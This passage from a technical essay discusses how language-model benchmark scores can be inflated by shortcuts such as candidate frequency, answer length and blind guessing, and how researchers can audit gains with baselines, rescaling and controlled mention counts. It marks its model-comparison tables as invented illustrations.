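The opposite mistake is to assume a model is cheating whenever it succeeds without the full input. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options without the questions. All scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions where chance accuracy is about 25%.

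Balepur and colleagues then read the reasoning that three of the models had written before answering, and some of it was shallow. One question is about the best way to demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, the correct answer, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

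More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question and also chose the right answer, its guess matched the real question in 83% of cases on ARC, compared with 9% when the answer was wrong. Working out a question from its possible answers takes knowledge of science, which is what the test is supposed to measure. (Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that some questions were in the training data.)

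On a story test, a passage-only reader might follow the plot and predict who will act next. That would be a real achievement, but its score would look the same as that of a reader that counts names. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking how often each agrees with the counting rule.

Researchers can also withhold the candidates instead of the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 language models on 15 benchmarks, with and without candidates. Large models scored much higher when they could reason after seeing the candidates than when they had to answer without them. When they had to finish reasoning before seeing the candidates, their scores remained a good guide to their scores without candidates. A gain that appears only when a model can reason after seeing the candidates is therefore weaker evidence that the model is better at answering the questions.

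### HellaSwag without the beginning of the text

HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text, shows how easily such results can be misread. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) removed the text and kept only the four possible endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, compared with about 25% if the models had guessed at random without the text. The results were similar when they replaced the text with the filler "Lorem ipsum dolor".

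The 68% includes questions that a model gets wrong both times in the same way, so it does not measure accuracy. The table splits the results for three of the ten models. All three choose the ending with the highest average log-probability per token.

| | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, right | 32% | 43% | 60% |
| Same answer, wrong | 39% | 26% | 12% |
| Right only with the text | 14% | 19% | 24% |
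| Right only without the text | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Different wrong answers | 10% | 7% | 3% |

Pythia and Qwen both keep about 71% of their answers, but more than half of those Pythia keeps are wrong. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the text is not decisive in about 68% of cases. This fairly describes the models' choices, but the text still raises accuracy by 9 points for Pythia, 15 for Llama and 22 for Qwen.

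In the same figures, Qwen leads Llama by 22 points with the text (84% to 62%) and by 15 points without it (62% to 47%). Most of Qwen's lead therefore doesn't depend on the text. Qwen may be better at picking endings that sound natural, but it may also be better at guessing what the missing text was about, and these scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The length of the endings is another cue. Llama was right on 72% of questions when the correct ending was the longest and on 59% when a wrong ending was the longest. Chizhov and colleagues removed questions with large differences in ending length, language errors or several good answers. They also removed every question that at least seven of the ten models could answer without the text. They published the remaining 1,525 of 10,042 questions as GoldenSwag. The smaller models score below chance on GoldenSwag without the text,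 partly because the filtering removed many of the questions they had answered correctly.

### Guessing common answers a thousand times

Frequency can also inflate a gain on tests without a candidate set, if the same few answers keep coming up. In repeated sampling, a model tries each problem many times, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. Coverage is the share of problems solved. In earlier work, a very small model, Pythia-160M, had 0.27% coverage on the MATH set of competition problems with one attempt per problem and 57% with 10,000.

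*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) compares such gains with a rule that doesn't use the problem text and guesses the training set's answers in order, from most to least common. This is a maximum-frequency baseline with many guesses instead of one. The table gives coverage after 1,000 attempts per problem, with samples from Llama 3 70B.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 samples from the model | 97% |
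| 10 samples, then 990 common answers | 91% |
| 1,000 common answers | 73% |

Guessing alone solves almost three quarters of the problems. If the model makes ten real attempts, replacing its other 990 samples with blind guesses lowers the score by only 6 points. All the Pythia models did worse than guessing. Yona and colleagues read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model (12 billion parameters) reached the right answer, and found faulty reasoning in nine.

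The comparison somewhat favours the guessing rule, because it never repeats an answer, while a model often gives the same answer many times. The MATH results also come from only 128 problems. Still, the rule isn't good at mathematics, so at least part of a weak model's gain from repeated sampling is probably poor evidence of its ability.

### An audit of two invented models

Given the mixture of samples and guesses, researchers using any test with a candidate set can sort the questions by whether the counting rule gets them right, rather than comparing only total scores. The example uses 2,500 questions, about as many as the CBT has for names, and the rule is right on 838 of them (33.5%). All the counts for models A and B are invented, but their totals match the scores of the general and simplified Recurrent Entity Networks.

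| | Questions | Model A | Model B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule right | 838 | 560 (66.8%) | 780 (93.1%) | 220 |
| Counting rule wrong | 1,662 | 650 (39.1%) | 760 (45.7%) | 110 |
| All | 2,500 | 1,210 (48.4%) | 1,540 (61.6%) | 330 |

Two thirds of the gain comes from questions that counting already solves, although these make up only a third of the test. On the remaining questions, accuracy rises by 6.6 points, half as much as on the whole test.

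Model A gets 1,290 questions wrong, including 278 where the most frequent candidate is right. If model B's improvement were general, it would correct the same share of A's errors in both groups, and about 71 of its 330 extra correct answers would fall in this group and 259 in the other. The actual split in the table is 220 and 110, so model B's gain is concentrated in questions where the most frequent candidate is right.

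*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) gives a real example from a task that involves judging whether one statement follows from another. In this task, a pattern in word frequencies often predicts the right answer. Language models tended to be right when the pattern agreed with the answer and were more often wrong when it was weak or misleading. The difference was larger in models trained specifically on this kind of task.

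### Why the split does not prove the cause

The cause may simply be that the passage contains more information about a main character, which may also explain the accuracy of Kadlec and colleagues' reader on frequent and rare answers. If so, a model that is better at matching descriptions will also improve most on the questions that counting solves.

Frequency also affects the 110 extra correct answers in the other group. If the second most frequent candidate is right, a model that favours frequent names still has an advantage over one that doesn't. But such a model will sometimes wrongly pick the most frequent candidate. Model B might read much better than A but lose part of its improvement this way, and 110 would then be too low an estimate of what better reading contributed.

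The models' wrong answers are better evidence of whether the gain comes from frequency. Suppose that on the 1,662 questions where the most frequent candidate is wrong, A picks it 200 times and B picks it 450 times. Including correct picks, A chooses the most frequent candidate on 30% of all questions and B on 49%, although it is the answer to only 33.5%. This would be good evidence that B relies on frequency more than it should. If both models made this mistake about equally often, better reading would be a more likely explanation for the gain.

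Researchers also need to know how many answers changed in each direction. A net gain of 110 could mean that B corrects 110 of A's errors and makes no new ones, or that it corrects 500 and makes 390 new ones. The margin of error is about ±21 questions in the first case and ±58 in the second. Published totals don't include this, so an audit needs each model's answer to every question.

### Rescaling against chance and against counting

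When only total scores are available, researchers can use the formula that corrected the Who-did-What scores for chance, with any baseline in place of chance:

rescaled score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Yona and colleagues use the same formula for repeated sampling, where Llama's 97% becomes (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73) = 0.89. The simplified Recurrent Entity Network scores 0.616 on names, which becomes (0.616 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.573 with chance as the baseline and (0.616 − 0.335)/0.665 = 0.423 with the counting rule as the baseline.

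| Network | Accuracy | Against chance | Against counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, names | 0.484 | 0.427 | 0.224 |
| Simplified, names | 0.616 | 0.573 | 0.423 |
| General, common nouns | 0.540 | 0.489 | 0.360 |
| Simplified, common nouns | 0.588 | 0.542 | 0.427 |

Rescaling helps compare tests on which counting works to different degrees. The simplified network scores higher on names than on common nouns before rescaling, and about the same on both when measured against counting. A memory network that scored 31.8% on names, well above chance, has a negative score after rescaling.

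Rescaling can't show where a gain comes from, because it divides every gain on the same test by the same number, whatever the cause. Rescaling raises the simplified network's lead on names from 0.132 to 0.198, so a reader could easily think that correcting for frequency had strengthened the result.

The rescaled score equals a model's accuracy on the questions that counting gets wrong only if the model answers all the questions that counting gets right. In the audit, Model B answers 780 of those 838 correctly, so its rescaled score of 42.3% is close to its actual accuracy of 45.7% on the questions that counting gets wrong. Model A misses 278 of the 838, and the formula treats these misses as if they were failures on the harder questions. Its rescaled score is therefore 22.4%, although its actual accuracy on the harder questions is 39.1%. As a result, Model B's gain over Model A beyond counting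 appears to be almost 20 points, when it is actually 6.6.

### Adding and removing mentions

To test whether the number of times a candidate is mentioned affects a model's answer, researchers have to change that number and leave the rest of the question alone. They could add sentences about Mr. Cropper and the weather that keep Baxter as the right answer. If the model switches from Baxter to Cropper as mentions of Cropper increase, frequency is the likely cause.

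In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found evidence that mentioning a word makes language models more likely to produce it. They put a random word, such as "Promotion", before questions like what colour mangoes are on the inside. In all five models they tested, the word became more likely as an answer, often by a factor of 10 to 100, though it usually remained improbable. They traced the effect to between 3% and 10% of the attention heads, and switching these off removed most of it. Researchers could also switch off the same heads on a reading test and see which correct answers disappear. However, Niu and colleagues compared one mention with none, and the step from one mention to five may work differently.

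Other studies repeat whole statements. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, gave language models contradictory retrieved texts and found that the models tended to favour the claim that appeared more often. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports that repeating a claim can change a model's answer, but sometimes has no effect or stops having one after a while. Unlike a repeated name, though, a repeated claim is something a reader may reasonably take as evidence if the sources seem independent.

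The experiment by Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents*, comes closer to what a reading test would need. They gave models written instructions for ALFWorld, a text game in which a model carries out household tasks. At 165 points in the game, they chose an action that was relevant to the task but impossible at that moment, such as opening a microwave. In that example, they inserted the word "microwave" into the instructions 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times. They always used the same places for the insertions and filled the unused ones with neutral phrases, so the number of words stayed constant. The models scored the same list of possible actions each time.

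The impossible action became more probable with every increase in the keyword count. Each extra mention raised the action's log-probability by an average of 0.74 for the language model Qwen3.5-9B, which roughly doubles its probability, and by 2.66 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, a factor of 14. As a check, the researchers replaced the keyword with a neutral word in the version with eight mentions, which made the action much less probable. Replacing an unrelated word that occurred equally often had little effect.

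Scores can change without changing many decisions. In a separate experiment, the model was free to choose its next move in a game, and the repeated word came from a possible action that differed from the one in a successful run. The share of cases in which the model chose that action rose by only about 0.9 percentage points per mention, or 7 points from zero mentions to eight. For a reading test, researchers should therefore report how many answers change as well as how much the scores change.

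Yang and colleagues also showed the models the same instructions as an image. Repetition then had a weaker effect on which action the models preferred, but it still made the repeated word a more likely answer when the researchers asked which object occurred most often. A model can therefore have information about frequency and make less use of it when choosing an action.

This experiment is on planning, and the added phrases were procedural, so they might have acted as advice to the model. A version for the CBT would have to spread neutral mentions evenly through the passage, because a name added only at the end would also be the most recent one. It should also remove mentions, for example by replacing a name with "he". Removing mentions makes the passage harder to follow but adding them does not, so a similar effect in both directions would be more convincing than an effect in only one.

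### Crossing normalisation with balanced questions

Adding mentions can show that a model uses frequency, but not how much of the gain from dropping a normalisation step comes from frequency. To measure that, researchers need four scores. They would train the simplified Recurrent Entity Network with and without that step, then test each version on the original questions and on a set where all candidates have the same number of mentions. The scores in this table are invented.

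| | Original questions | Balanced, if frequency explains the gain | Balanced, if something else does |
|---|---|---|---|
| With division | 48% | 40% | 40% |
| Without division | 62% | 41% | 54% |
| Gain from dropping it | 14 points | 1 point | 14 points |

The part of the gain that depends on unequal counts is the gain on the original questions minus the gain on the balanced ones. This difference is 13 points in one case and zero in the other, and a real result would probably fall in between. All four scores come from the same simplified network, so its missing matrices can't affect this comparison, although they do affect the published one.

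Balanced passages are hard to find in real books, but this network reads only five-word windows, so researchers can balance a passage by repeating its windows instead of writing new text. Using Cropper's four windows three times each, Esther's three windows four times each and Baxter's single window twelve times gives each name twelve windows. The common nouns on the list would also need to be brought to twelve. This keeps all the original evidence and removes only the difference in counts.

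The repeated windows would be unlike any in the training data, and this alone may lower the accuracy of both versions. Training a second pair of networks on balanced stories would avoid this problem but test something different. Those networks would not learn to favour frequent candidates, so any remaining gain would show whether the division does harm in other ways, for example by causing the network to lose information from early windows.

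Each version also needs several training runs. In Kadlec and colleagues' results, scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of up to 2.5 points. At that level of variation, the difference between two gains, each based on one run per version, would have a standard deviation of up to 5 points. Ten runs per version would reduce this to about 1.6 points, which is precise enough to tell a contribution of 13 points from one of 5.
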